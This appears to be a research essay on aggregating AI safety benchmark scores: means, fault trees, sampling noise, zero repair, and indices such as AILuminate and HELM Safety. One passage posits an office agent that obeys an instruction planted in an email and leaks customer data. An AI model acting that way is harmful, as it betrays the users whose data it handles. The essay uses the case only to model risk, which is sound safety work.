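As Pitis explains, Harsanyi's theorem requires a linear sum only when the inputs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Safety scores are usually pass rates. If a pass rate of s in any category has utility f(s), the theorem leads to a weighted sum of the f(sᵢ), which ranks models exactly as the quasi-arithmetic mean with generator f does. The theorem supports the arithmetic mean of pass rates only if utility is linear in the pass rate, so that the hundredth failure in a category does as much harm as the first.

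A tester can check whether the arithmetic mean is suitable by asking whether a guaranteed pass rate of 0.75 is exactly as good as a coin toss between 0.99 and 0.51. Only someone who is indifferent in every such case should use the arithmetic mean.

The behavior of attackers and defenders can make the right mean more or less sensitive to low scores. If a security team can contain a few incidents of one kind but not many, harm grows faster than the number of failures, which favors a mean that is more sensitive to low scores. Persistent attackers have the opposite effect. Suppose each attacker picks one category at random and tries ten independent requests, and one success is enough. The attacker fails with probability s¹⁰, where s is the model's score in that category, so the right mean is a power mean with exponent 10. About 19% of attackers succeed against model A and 72% against model B,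 because B fails on 12% of requests in every category. The geometric mean would wrongly rank B above A in this case.

The other means are therefore compatible with expected utility. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proves a general version of this. If f is an increasing function whose range includes every value of a utility function U, and V = f⁻¹(U), then an agent that maximizes the expected value of U also maximizes the quasi-arithmetic mean of V with generator f. For example, when f is the logarithm, maximizing the geometric mean of V is the same as maximizing the expected value of log V.

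A commenter on the forum discussion *should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* objects that the phrase "geometric expectation of utility" makes no sense, because utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation an agent maximizes. The commenter is right about the word "utility", but this isn't an argument against using a geometric mean of pass rates, because the utilities are then the logarithms of the pass rates.

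### Unknown gravity and steeper weights

A tester who is unsure how severe a failure would be can still use the arithmetic mean if they have a probability for each possible value of dᵢ. Because expectation is linear, they can replace dᵢ with its expected value. The harder problem is that these probabilities may be little better than guesses.

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to assess answers to 173 dangerous scientific questions. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.81 on how workable an answer was, 0.77 on how much danger it added to public knowledge, and only 0.57 on a single overall rating of harmfulness. The benchmark's final formula multiplies the quality of the harmful help by a severity level from 1 to 5, which takes irreversibility into account. One fully harmful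 answer at the catastrophic level therefore counts the same as five at the lowest level, though many people would choose a far larger ratio.

Raising the weights of grave categories is the right response when the tester knows which they are. But an arithmetic mean with fixed weights cannot reproduce a different mean, such as the geometric mean. For example, X scores 0.99 and 0.50, its mirror image scores 0.50 and 0.99, and a third system scores 0.72 on both components. The geometric mean ranks the third system first, since each of the others gets 0.704. Under any weighted arithmetic mean, the scores of X and its mirror image add up to 1.49, so at least one of them gets 0.745 or higher and ranks above the third system.

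To get the same effect, the weights would have to depend on the results, as they do in the exponential mean. Suppose an opponent chooses the weights to make the weighted arithmetic mean as low as possible, but a penalty is added for moving away from equal weights. The exponential mean is the lowest total the opponent can reach when the penalty is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. The opponent's best choice is to make each weight proportional to exp(−xᵢ/b). For model A, that puts 21% of the weight on cyber offence when b = 1 and 99.9% when b = 0.1. As b approaches 0, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the minimum score. A tester who doesn't know which hazard is gravest therefore has a reason to use an exponential mean, with a smaller b for greater uncertainty.

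### Harms without a common unit, and harms that last

Expected harm also requires an exchange rate between different harms, such as stolen money and deaths. If nobody can defend one, that is a poor argument for a failure-sensitive mean of pass rates, such as the geometric mean, and a better one for judging each hazard separately. The geometric mean does not need a common unit, but the amounts that lack one here are harms, and the geometric mean of a model's harms is zero, a perfect total, if the model does no harm in just one category, however much it does in the others.

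The case for the geometric mean is stronger when harm is irreversible. If a disaster in any year would be final, the probability of surviving several years is the product of the yearly probabilities, provided each is conditional on having survived the years before. Two years at 0.75 each then give a better chance of survival than one at 0.99 and one at 0.50.

But pass rates like those of A and B are far too low to reassure us about such hazards. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a thousand independent exposures without a failure is 37%. At one in ten thousand, it is 90%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a standard evaluation can miss risks that appear only at deployment scale. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast behavior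 over up to a thousand times as many queries. For irreversible hazards, a good estimate of this kind is more useful than a different average of common failures.

### Aversion to concentrated harm

Someone may also care about who bears the harm. Ten small losses spread over ten groups can seem better than one group bearing the whole total, even if the sums are equal. Cousins bases an account of such preferences on five standard axioms of welfare economics, in which each group has a value:

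- Raising any group's value raises the aggregate.
- Relabeling the groups, along with their weights, changes nothing.
- The ranking of options has no jumps.
- Groups whose values are the same under two options don't affect which option ranks higher.
- Multiplying every value by the same positive number never changes the ranking.

A rule that satisfies all five conditions must rank options by a sum of logarithms or powers, according to the Debreu-Gorman theorem. Cousins adds homogeneity and the condition that the aggregate is 1 when every value is 1, which together turn the sums into power means.

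None of these axioms favors equality, so they allow the quadratic mean of safety scores, which gives X 0.784 and Y 0.75. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle rules out that mean. It requires that greater equality with an unchanged average never count as worse, and it underlies Cousins's limits on p for benefits and harms. The arithmetic mean satisfies the principle for both benefits and harms because transfers don't change it, so this version of the principle gives no reason to abandon the arithmetic mean.

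The choice of p in training affects how losses are distributed across groups. Cousins trained income classifiers to minimize a power mean of five racial groups' losses. As p rose from 1 to 32, losses generally increased for the white and Asian groups and decreased for the others. The first large decrease was for the Black group, which made up about 10% of the data. Losses for the Native American group, under 1% of the data, fell sharply at higher values of p.

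Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take a stronger position. They design an objective for AI agents that protects people's power to reach their goals, which they measure in bits. A transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must strictly increase the total, which excludes the arithmetic mean. They also require that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Their aggregate is

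−log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where Iₕ is the power of person h and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. For a fixed number of people, it ranks options as an exponential mean does. With ξ = 1 and two people at 2 bits each, nothing can compensate for a fall to 1 bit. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they recommend a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power.

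Safety scores cannot exceed 1, so with only two categories, every mean limits how far one score can fall and still be offset by a rise in the other. If both start at 0.75, raising one to 1 can offset a fall in the other to 0.50 under the arithmetic mean, 0.56 under the geometric mean, 0.60 under the harmonic mean and 0.68 under the exponential mean with b = 0.1.

These fairness arguments apply to safety suites only if different categories have different victims. Fairness is a good reason to use p below 1 when the scores measure how well a model protects speakers of different languages, but a weaker reason when the categories are fraud and cyber offence, which may hurt the same people.

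Some views about fairness don't fit any of these means. Suppose one version of a filter scores 1 at protecting group 1 and 0.25 at protecting group 2, and another version does the reverse. A person may prefer to choose between the versions by coin toss rather than impose either one, because the toss gives both groups the same chance. An expected-utility maximizer who rates the versions equally must be indifferent between the toss and either version, and StrivingForLegibility notes that expressing the utility with a different mean doesn't change this. Combining two means can capture the preference for the toss. If we take the arithmetic mean of each group's scores over the coin's two outcomes, and then the geometric mean across groups, the toss scores 0.625 and either version alone scores 0.5.

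### Failures that interact

All the quasi-arithmetic means fail when the importance of one weakness depends on another. Suppose an office agent can leak customer data in two ways. It may obey an instruction that an attacker planted in an email, in which case an output filter may still stop the leak. Or it may by mistake save the data in a public folder, which the filter doesn't check. Agents J and K use the same filter, and all the failures are independent.

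| | Agent J | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Score for resisting planted instructions | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Score for avoiding the public folder | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a leak if the filter catches 95% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Chance of a leak if the filter catches 10% | 28.5% | 18.1% |

J is safer than K when both have the good filter, and K is safer when both have the poor one, even though their filter scores are tied in each case. Cousins's fourth axiom rules out this reversal, as does the replacement axiom combined with strict increase. With equal weights, the arithmetic and geometric means rank K first in both cases. Other weights can put J first, but they also do so in both cases.

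An answer can also give an attacker real help when each fact in it is harmless on its own, so scoring the facts separately would miss the danger. *SciHazard* therefore rates how hard it is to assemble scattered public facts into a working method.

### Alternatives to averaging

A fault tree can represent the leak correctly. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, analysts start from the harm and trace back to its causes, using AND gates where several failures must coincide and OR gates where any one is enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that causes the harm if all of them occur. The leak has two cut sets. One is the planted instruction together with the filter's miss, and the other is the public folder mistake alone. In the any-failure model, every component is a cut set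 on its own, while in the all-layers model the only cut set contains every layer.

This approach requires analysts to find all the important routes to harm, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that risk modeling for the most advanced AI "remains nascent" compared with other safety-critical sectors. Analysts also need probabilities of real events, but a benchmark score is closer to what *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a key risk indicator, which gives only indirect evidence of risk.

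If failures share causes, analysts can represent the dependence between them with a Bayesian network. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes such networks as promising but calls for simpler, standardized ways to build them and set their probabilities. A network of ten components that can each work or fail needs up to 1,023 probabilities, instead of ten scores.

The Choquet integral still produces a single score, but it gives a weight to every group of categories as well as to each category alone. For two components, it equals the lower score plus the difference between the scores times the weight of the better component. X therefore gets 0.50 + 0.49μ, where μ is the weight of its first component alone, and Y gets 0.75 whatever the weights. With μ = 0.5, X gets the arithmetic mean, 0.745. If both components have to work, the tester can set μ = 0.2, which gives 0.598.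 If one good component is nearly enough, μ = 0.9 gives 0.941. But with ten categories, the tester has to justify 1,022 weights or assume that most groups don't interact.

Separate thresholds require far fewer assumptions, because they need neither a common unit nor a model of how failures combine. The tester sets a minimum score for each hazard, rejects any AI model that falls below one, and compares the rest using whatever mean suits the purpose.

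Abhishek and colleagues recommend a threshold on the average log-risk of the worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower overall average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but does worse in this tail (3.78 against 3.50). A limit of 3.6 would exclude only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They caution that sampling error leaves some neighboring models indistinguishable, so they sort models into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly.

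Evaluators also have to justify where they set each threshold, and thresholds do not stop risks from accumulating across categories. If a model scores exactly 0.90 in each of ten categories and its failures are independent, it has only a 35% chance of safely handling one request from every category.

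## What failure-sensitive means cost: noise, zeros and incentives

A mean that exposes severe failures gives low scores more influence on the result, so errors in measuring those scores also affect it more. This matters because testers often estimate a category's score from only a few dozen items.

### Sampling error

de Carvalho derives a central limit theorem for quasi-arithmetic means. Suppose a tester draws n scores independently from one distribution, and let μ be the quasi-arithmetic mean of the whole distribution. For large n, the sample's mean is approximately normal around μ, with variance

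var(f(X)) / (n·f′(μ)²).

The ordinary average of the transformed scores is approximately normal, and transforming it back multiplies small errors by the slope of f⁻¹, which is 1/f′(μ). For the geometric mean, the standard error is therefore μ times the standard deviation of log X, divided by √n. Scores near 0 make this standard deviation large because they lie far apart on a logarithmic scale.

Most suites have a fixed list of categories, and the error comes from the limited number of items in each. The same approximation then gives

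variance of M ≈ sum over i of [f′(xᵢ)/(n·f′(M))]² · xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of items in category i. The term in square brackets is the effect on the mean of a small change in xᵢ. The table applies the formula to model A (0.99 in nine categories and 0.10 in cyber offence) and model B (0.88 in all ten), with 100 items per category.

| Mean | Model A | Standard error of A | Higher | Gap between A and B, in standard errors |
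|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.901 | 0.004 | A | 1.9 |
| Geometric | 0.787 | 0.024 | B | 3.6 |
| Harmonic | 0.524 | 0.082 | B | 4.3 |
| Exponential, b = 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.030 | B | 17 |

The geometric mean of A is almost six times as noisy as the arithmetic mean, and 99% of its variance comes from cyber offence. The tester would need about 4,500 cyber offence items instead of 100 to make the geometric mean as precise as the arithmetic mean.

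The geometric mean is noisier, but it increases the gap between the models proportionally more than it increases the error, so this comparison is no less certain. The noise becomes a problem when two models share a weakness. If a tester ran two models identical to A, their arithmetic means would typically differ by about 0.006 and their geometric means by about 0.034, although neither model is safer.

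The exponential mean does well here because the bracketed terms always add up to 1, so its standard error can't exceed that of the noisiest category. For the geometric mean, the terms add up to M times the average of 1/xᵢ. This sum is 1.5 for A and grows without limit as a score approaches 0.

### Bias and false weaknesses

Noise also lowers these means on average. If half of all test runs give a category 0.05 and half give it 0.15, the average score is the true 0.10, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a score of 0.087. Power means with p below 1 and exponential means with positive b are concave functions of the whole list of scores, so by Jensen's inequality the expected result of a noisy test is at most the true mean. The arithmetic mean has no such bias.

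Suppose that a model's true score is 0.90 in each of ten categories and the tester uses 50 items per category. Every mean of the true scores is 0.90, but the expected results are lower:

| Rule | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.900 |
| Geometric | 0.899 |
| Harmonic | 0.898 |
| Exponential, b = 0.1 | 0.892 |
| Minimum | 0.831 |

The bias is negligible for the geometric and harmonic means but serious for the minimum. In 22% of runs, at least one category scores 0.80 or less, and a tester who reports the lowest score will report a weakness that does not exist. With 500 items per category, the expected minimum rises to about 0.88, so a laboratory that uses fewer items will tend to report a lower minimum for the same model.

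### Zeros and how testers repair them

Suppose the tester has only 20 cyber offence items. A model with a true score of 0.10 has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of giving no safe responses. If this happens to A, its geometric mean is 0. With one safe response, it would be 0.73. That one response would raise the arithmetic mean from 0.891 to 0.896 and the exponential mean with b = 0.1 from 0.23 to 0.28.

Testers who want to keep the geometric mean usually replace the zero with something larger. A floor raises any score below a chosen level to that level. Smoothing adds a few imaginary responses before the tester calculates the share of safe ones. The table shows A's geometric mean when one score comes from 20 responses, none of them safe, and the other nine scores stay at 0.99.

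| Repair | Cyber offence score used | Geometric mean of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.497 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.625 |
| Half an imaginary safe response and half an unsafe one | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| One imaginary response of each kind | 0.045 | 0.727 |
| Upper 95% confidence bound | 0.139 | 0.814 |

With ten categories, lowering the floor tenfold cuts the result by a fifth. The floor therefore determines how much a complete failure can lower the score, which the choice of mean was supposed to determine.

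Smoothing amounts to choosing another generator. If the tester adds α safe and α unsafe responses to m real ones, a score of x becomes (mx + α)/(m + 2α). When every category has m items, the geometric mean of the smoothed scores ranks models exactly as the mean with generator log(x + α/m) does. With α = 1 and m = 20, the generator is log(x + 0.05), and the Arrow-Pratt measure at a score of 0.10 falls from 10 to 6.7. Because the generator depends on m, two laboratories that use the same α but run tests of different sizes are using different means.

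A hierarchical estimate moves every score toward the suite's average and moves noisy scores further. A simple version multiplies each category score's distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + v), where v is the score's sampling variance and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across categories. The tester has to estimate τ. In the example with ten equal categories, that estimate is close to 0, so the method removes most of the false weakness.

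It can also remove a real weakness. Suppose A handles 2 of 20 cyber offence items safely and 99 of 100 items in every other category. If the tester sets τ to 0.27, which is the spread of A's own scores, the estimate for cyber offence is 0.15 and A's geometric mean is 0.818. If the tester sets τ to 0.10, perhaps because other models' scores vary that much, the estimate rises to 0.35 and A's mean to 0.891, which puts A ahead of B.

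Using confidence bounds involves a similar choice. A cautious tester might replace each score with its lower bound, but if a model gives no safe responses in 20, that bound is still 0. Using lower bounds also penalizes short tests, since a model that passes all 20 items has a 95% lower bound of only 0.86. The upper bound avoids the zero, but it rewards a developer for testing a weak category as little as possible.

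A tester who uses the minimum can limit false alarms by reporting a weakness only when the evidence for it is strong. In the example with 50 items per category, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires flagging only categories that score 0.76 or less. The tester would then flag a category with a true score of 0.80 in only 29% of runs. Statistics can't determine how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm, but someone who thinks it is much worse should accept more false alarms.

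### Measured intervals for a compliance score

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, measured how the choice of mean affects uncertainty. Their score combines accuracy, explainability and robustness rather than hazard categories. They measure each component at increasing levels of difficulty, for example by swapping more and more of the extreme values in the data. They then apply a mean to every combination of the three measurements and average the results.

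They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 700 records from a German dataset of loan applicants and tested both on another 300. To estimate uncertainty, they used a paired bootstrap, resampling the 300 test records 2,000 times and recalculating all three components on each resample. This accounts for errors that the components share.

| Mean | Logistic regression | Width of 95% interval | Random forest | Width of 95% interval |
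|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.631 | 0.058 | 0.672 | 0.054 |
| Geometric | 0.535 | 0.075 | 0.601 | 0.066 |
| Root mean square | 0.699 | 0.046 | 0.721 | 0.045 |

The geometric mean has the widest intervals, and the root mean square, which gives more weight to high scores, has the narrowest. Sokolov and colleagues found the same order in a second experiment that simulated 1,000 episodes of an AI agent whose actions pass through two checks. Across the six combinations of data and model, the geometric interval is 20% to 79% wider than the arithmetic one. As with models A and B, the gap between the two loan models is larger under the geometric mean (0.066) than under the arithmetic mean (0.041).

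Sokolov and colleagues propose three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is above the required score, fail if it is all below, and undecided otherwise. A wider interval leaves more systems undecided. Ignoring errors that the scores share can make the interval too narrow. When they multiplied the scores of two models they had tested on the same 300 records, they got 0.827, with an interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the errors as independent gave 0.796 to 0.857, so with a required score of 0.79 the system would pass when the correct verdict is undecided. Hazard categories usually have separate prompts, which removes this source of shared error, but an overly lenient judge can still inflate all their scores together.

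The usual methods for computing a confidence interval for a minimum work when one component is clearly the lowest, but they can fail when two are nearly tied. Near ties are common in a safety suite where every category scores about 0.90. When components were nearly tied, the bootstrap interval was narrower than the linear-approximation interval, by 27% for one model and 23% for the other, and neither method is guaranteed to be valid in this case.

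The choice of test design added more uncertainty than sampling error did. In the agent experiment, disturbing the data with random noise instead of swapping extreme values raised every score by 1.1 to 3.4 confidence interval widths. The intervals don't reflect this difference because a confidence interval only accounts for sampling error within one test design.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic mean to a failure-sensitive geometric mean in 2010. The index, which began in 1990, scores countries on life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* still describes it as a geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* uses the index to show that progress has slowed, with a global rise of only 0.001 in 2025.

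Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), two UNDP officials, explained the switch in *Measuring Wellbeing*. They objected that the arithmetic mean let a country offset poor health with high income at a constant rate, however poor its health already was. They also valued that multiplying one component by a constant does not change the rankings under a geometric mean. They acknowledged that a component at its lower bound reduces the whole index to 0, and suggested treating the bounds as the lowest levels at which a society could survive.

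The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs in the new formula. Because the index rises with both income and life expectancy, it implies a price for a year of life, the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated this price as $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore raise the index. The price was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), he added that the index's implied value for extra schooling was now many times its economic return.

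The price was low in Zimbabwe because the geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithm is extremely steep near zero. Income per person there was $176, barely above the lower bound of $163, so the country's income score was about 0.01. At that level, a tiny gain in income could offset a large loss in health, while health gains had almost no effect on the index. Ravallion found that Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. A developer whose AI model scores 0.01 on cyber offence has the same problem. Large improvements on self-harm hardly move the geometric mean, and a small gain on cyber offence can hide a serious decline elsewhere.

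In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, UNDP's head of research, Rodríguez (2010), replied that the index measures people's capabilities and not the value of their lives. He said the trade-offs only show that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He also argued that the practical effect was small, since sub-Saharan Africa's index was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

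Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could not defend the new formula on the grounds that it limits substitution and also call its trade-offs irrelevant, because substitution is a matter of trade-offs. He is right, and likewise a tester who adopts the geometric mean to limit compensation between safety scores should be willing to defend the rates at which it trades one score for another.

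Ravallion agreed that the old formula allowed too much substitution, but preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. This index applies a concave function to each component and averages the results, so it ranks countries the same way as the quasi-arithmetic mean generated by that function. The dispute was therefore partly about which generator to use. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs while the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings, and proposes dropping the axioms that cause each problem.

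Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, recommends returning to the arithmetic mean. He argues that an extra year of life should count equally in every country, whereas under the geometric mean it counts for less where income and schooling are low. UNDP had defended the geometric mean partly by arguing that changes in any component should not go unnoticed. Anand's counterexample is a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If the first score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at 0.

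Anand's argument applies to safety when harms add up, because preventing a self-harm failure is then worth the same whether or not the model also helps hackers. The argument is weaker when one severe failure is enough to rule out a release, since improvements in other areas should not change that decision.

He also criticizes UNDP's treatment of zeros. In a related index of gender inequality, UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%, and Anand asks why it did not choose 0.01% or 0.001%. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out to him that such replacements create a "horrendous discontinuity". If a tester replaces only exact zeros, say with 0.01, a model that handles 1 item in 200 safely gets a lower overall score than a model that handles none. Raising every score below 0.01 to 0.01 avoids the jump but gives both models the same score.

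Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean may change few ranks when most profiles are similarly uneven. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, and found a rank correlation of 0.982 between the two versions. Italy moved the most, falling from 24th to 29th because its scores were unusually uneven. Noise was a bigger problem for some jurisdictions. When language models scored the Netherlands repeatedly, its score ranged from 30 to 50 out of 100.

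### What developers gain from improving

Developers who want a better overall score will spend where each dollar raises the mean most. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, that is whichever category has the cheapest points. Under the geometric mean, a point in A's cyber offence category raises the score as much as 9.9 points in any other, so developers would start there unless a point costs more than 9.9 times as much. Under the minimum, only work on cyber offence raises A's score, and the other categories can get worse without lowering it, as long as they stay above 0.10. If A's nine good scores all fell from 0.99 to 0.50, its minimum would stay at 0.10, while its geometric mean would drop from 0.787 to 0.426.

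Noise also gives developers an incentive to repeat a test and publish only the best result. On average, the best of five runs scores about 1.16 standard errors above a typical run. With 100 items per category, choosing the best run adds about 0.005 to A's arithmetic mean but nearly 0.03 to its geometric mean. Evaluators who use a failure-sensitive mean therefore have more reason to limit reruns or require developers to publish all of them.

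Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyze such incentives with a principal-agent model, in which one party sets the reward and another chooses how to respond. A benchmark designer publishes a weighted sum of item scores, and a laboratory decides how much effort to put into each way of improving its model. Effort is costly, and the laboratory dislikes risk. With a single item, the argument is short:

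1. Let v be the item's weight in the benchmark, w its value to society, x how easily effort improves it, s the variance of its score and r the laboratory's aversion to risk.
2. The laboratory works until another unit of effort costs more than it adds to the published score, which raises the item's expected score by v·x.
3. Society gains w·v·x, from which the designer subtracts the cost of effort, v²x/2, and the cost of risk, r·v²s/2.
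4. The difference is largest when v = w·x/(x + r·s).

The best weight therefore equals the item's social value if the score has no noise, and is smaller if the score is noisy or hard to improve. With many items, the same formula holds with matrices in place of numbers, and this version also covers activities that improve several items at once.

Haupt and colleagues estimated these quantities for a standard set of language-model tests. They took social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to help with, and measured costs and noise on small models. Few test items matched the work people most wanted AI to help with, and for every mathematics item there was a general-knowledge item that workers valued more. The cheapest way to improve an item was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for 50% of items, reinforcement learning for 35%, and pretraining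 (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14%. Items that needed pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that fine-tuning could fix, so under an equally weighted average, laboratories have an incentive to work on the items that fine-tuning can fix. Scores were also noisier on tests whose wrong answers were designed to fool weak models.

The survey leaves out safety, so these estimates do not show how to weight hazards. The model also assumes a linear score and, in its basic form, a single laboratory. When two laboratories compete for first place, the formula has the same form, but the risk-aversion term can become negative, which favors noisy items.

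The formula can still help judge a failure-sensitive mean, because any quasi-arithmetic mean acts like a weighted sum for small improvements. The geometric mean gives a category more weight when its score is low, but in this model a low score alone does not justify more weight. Suppose cyber offence scores 0.10 and another category scores 0.99, and the two are equally valuable, equally easy to improve and share no training activities. With 100 items in each category, the sampling variance for cyber offence is about nine times that of the other category, so its best weight is lower, yet the geometric mean gives it 9.9 times as much weight. The extra weight is justified if further failures do more damage in a category that already fails often, or if a neglected category is much easier to improve.

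## Combining benchmark suites and hazard categories

To produce a published safety index, testers score individual answers, combine them into a score for each test or hazard category, and then combine those scores into one overall score. Most indexes use the arithmetic mean for the last step. Replacing it with a mean that is more sensitive to failures seldom changes how the systems rank, partly because averaging in the earlier steps has already removed much of the difference between a system's good and bad results.

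### The worst grade or the pooled rate

MLCommons has used two very different rules for the last step. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial version with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories, tested on 13 chat models. An automatic evaluator marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Each category then gets one of five grades, from low to high risk, based mostly on how the model's share of unsafe answers compares with a reference model's. A share at least four times the reference model's counts as high risk.

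The overall grade is the worst of the seven category grades. Vidgen and colleagues also considered using the best grade or the most frequent one, but chose the worst to reduce the risk of overstating a model's safety. Five of the 13 models were high risk overall, but only three were high risk in every category. The overall grade doesn't show that the other two did better in at least one category.

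The thresholds differ between categories because they depend on the reference model's results. That model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% of prompts about sex-related crimes, so high risk starts at 1.2% in the first category and 12% in the second. A stricter limit for weapons is sensible, but this one comes from how the reference model happened to behave, not from a judgment about how severe the harm is.

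*AILuminate*, the full release that followed, replaced the worst-grade rule with grades based on the violation rate pooled across 12 hazards. Every grade except the top one depends on how a system's rate compares with that of a reference system. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is Poor if its rate is at least three times the reference rate, Fair if it is at least 1.5 times but less than three times, Good if it is more than half but less than 1.5 times, and Very Good if it is half or less.

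This change can greatly affect a model's grade. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 25% of the suicide and self-harm prompts in the trial version and to 0.2% of all the others. Only 1,810 of the 43,090 prompts concern suicide and self-harm, so the pooled rate would be 1.24%, about the same as the reference model's 1.2%. The model would be graded Good under the newer thresholds. Under the worst-grade rule it would be high risk, since 25% is almost 28 times the reference model's rate in that category.

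Pooling also weights each hazard by its number of prompts. In the trial version, 63% of the prompts were about hate, mainly because the testers repeated the same templates for many protected groups, not because anyone had decided that hate should count that much. *AILuminate* has its own set of prompts, but any pooled rate is weighted by prompt counts unless the testers balance the categories or reweight the results.

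The pooled rate is robust to some errors in sorting and judging answers. *AILuminate* assumes that a violating answer belongs to the same hazard as its prompt, although a prompt about defamation can produce an answer that helps with a crime. Filing a violation under the wrong hazard can change the worst category grade but never the pooled rate. False alarms are also a problem for the worst grade. Human annotators checked 660 answers that the trial version's evaluator had marked unsafe and agreed with only 54% of those judgments. Comparing a model with a reference model reduces the effect of such errors, provided the evaluator makes them equally often for both.

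MLCommons has kept v1.0 as its safety benchmark, with the same five grades. It has added results for French and a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a system's safeguards. The draft uses the same hazards and grading rules, and measures how far safety falls under attack. The official safety test has 12,000 private prompts per language, so the 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade allows at most 12 violations, and all 12 could be in the same category. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists overall grades for 15 systems. None is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. The two Fair systems, both from Mistral, are Good when they run with output moderation.

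### Equal weights for unequal parts

Giving every benchmark the same weight keeps the largest ones from dominating the average, but it gives each prompt in a small benchmark much more influence than each prompt in a large one. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 language models on five safety benchmarks and ranked them by the mean of the five scores. One benchmark has 100 plainly unsafe prompts and another has 58,492 questions about social bias, yet each counts for a fifth of the overall score. One changed answer on the small benchmark moves a model's overall score by 0.002, which could decide the order of two models with close scores.

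The five scores also measure different things. One benchmark includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and lowers a model's score for refusing them. A model can therefore offset harmful answers on the other tests by refusing fewer harmless requests on this one. That may be acceptable in an index of overall quality, but a higher safety score then doesn't imply fewer harmful answers.

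The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, not only on their models' answers. It sorts 37 indicators into six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts give letter grades in the domains they know, and each decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

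Anthropic comes first with 2.66, a C+, even though it has only a D+ for existential safety, the domain about preparing for extreme risks from advanced AI. The six lowest-ranked companies all have an F in that domain. If an F counts as 0, the geometric mean gives all six companies 0 and can't rank them. Their domain scores may be slightly above 0, since they average several experts' grades, but then the ranking would depend heavily on whether one expert gave a D instead of an F. An F also doesn't mean a company has done nothing, so counting it as 0 is a convention. The exponential mean is therefore a better way to penalize weak domains.

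The published letter grades are too coarse to recompute the index from. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have the same grade in five domains, and in the sixth Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. The institute averages the numeric scores behind the grades, and rounding those scores to letters hides the differences that put Z.ai ahead.

### The worst version of each request

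A safety test can also take the lowest score at a much earlier stage, across different versions of one request. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, do this in the Systemic Risk Index, hosted by the group EuroSafeAI. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering four risks from the European Union's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

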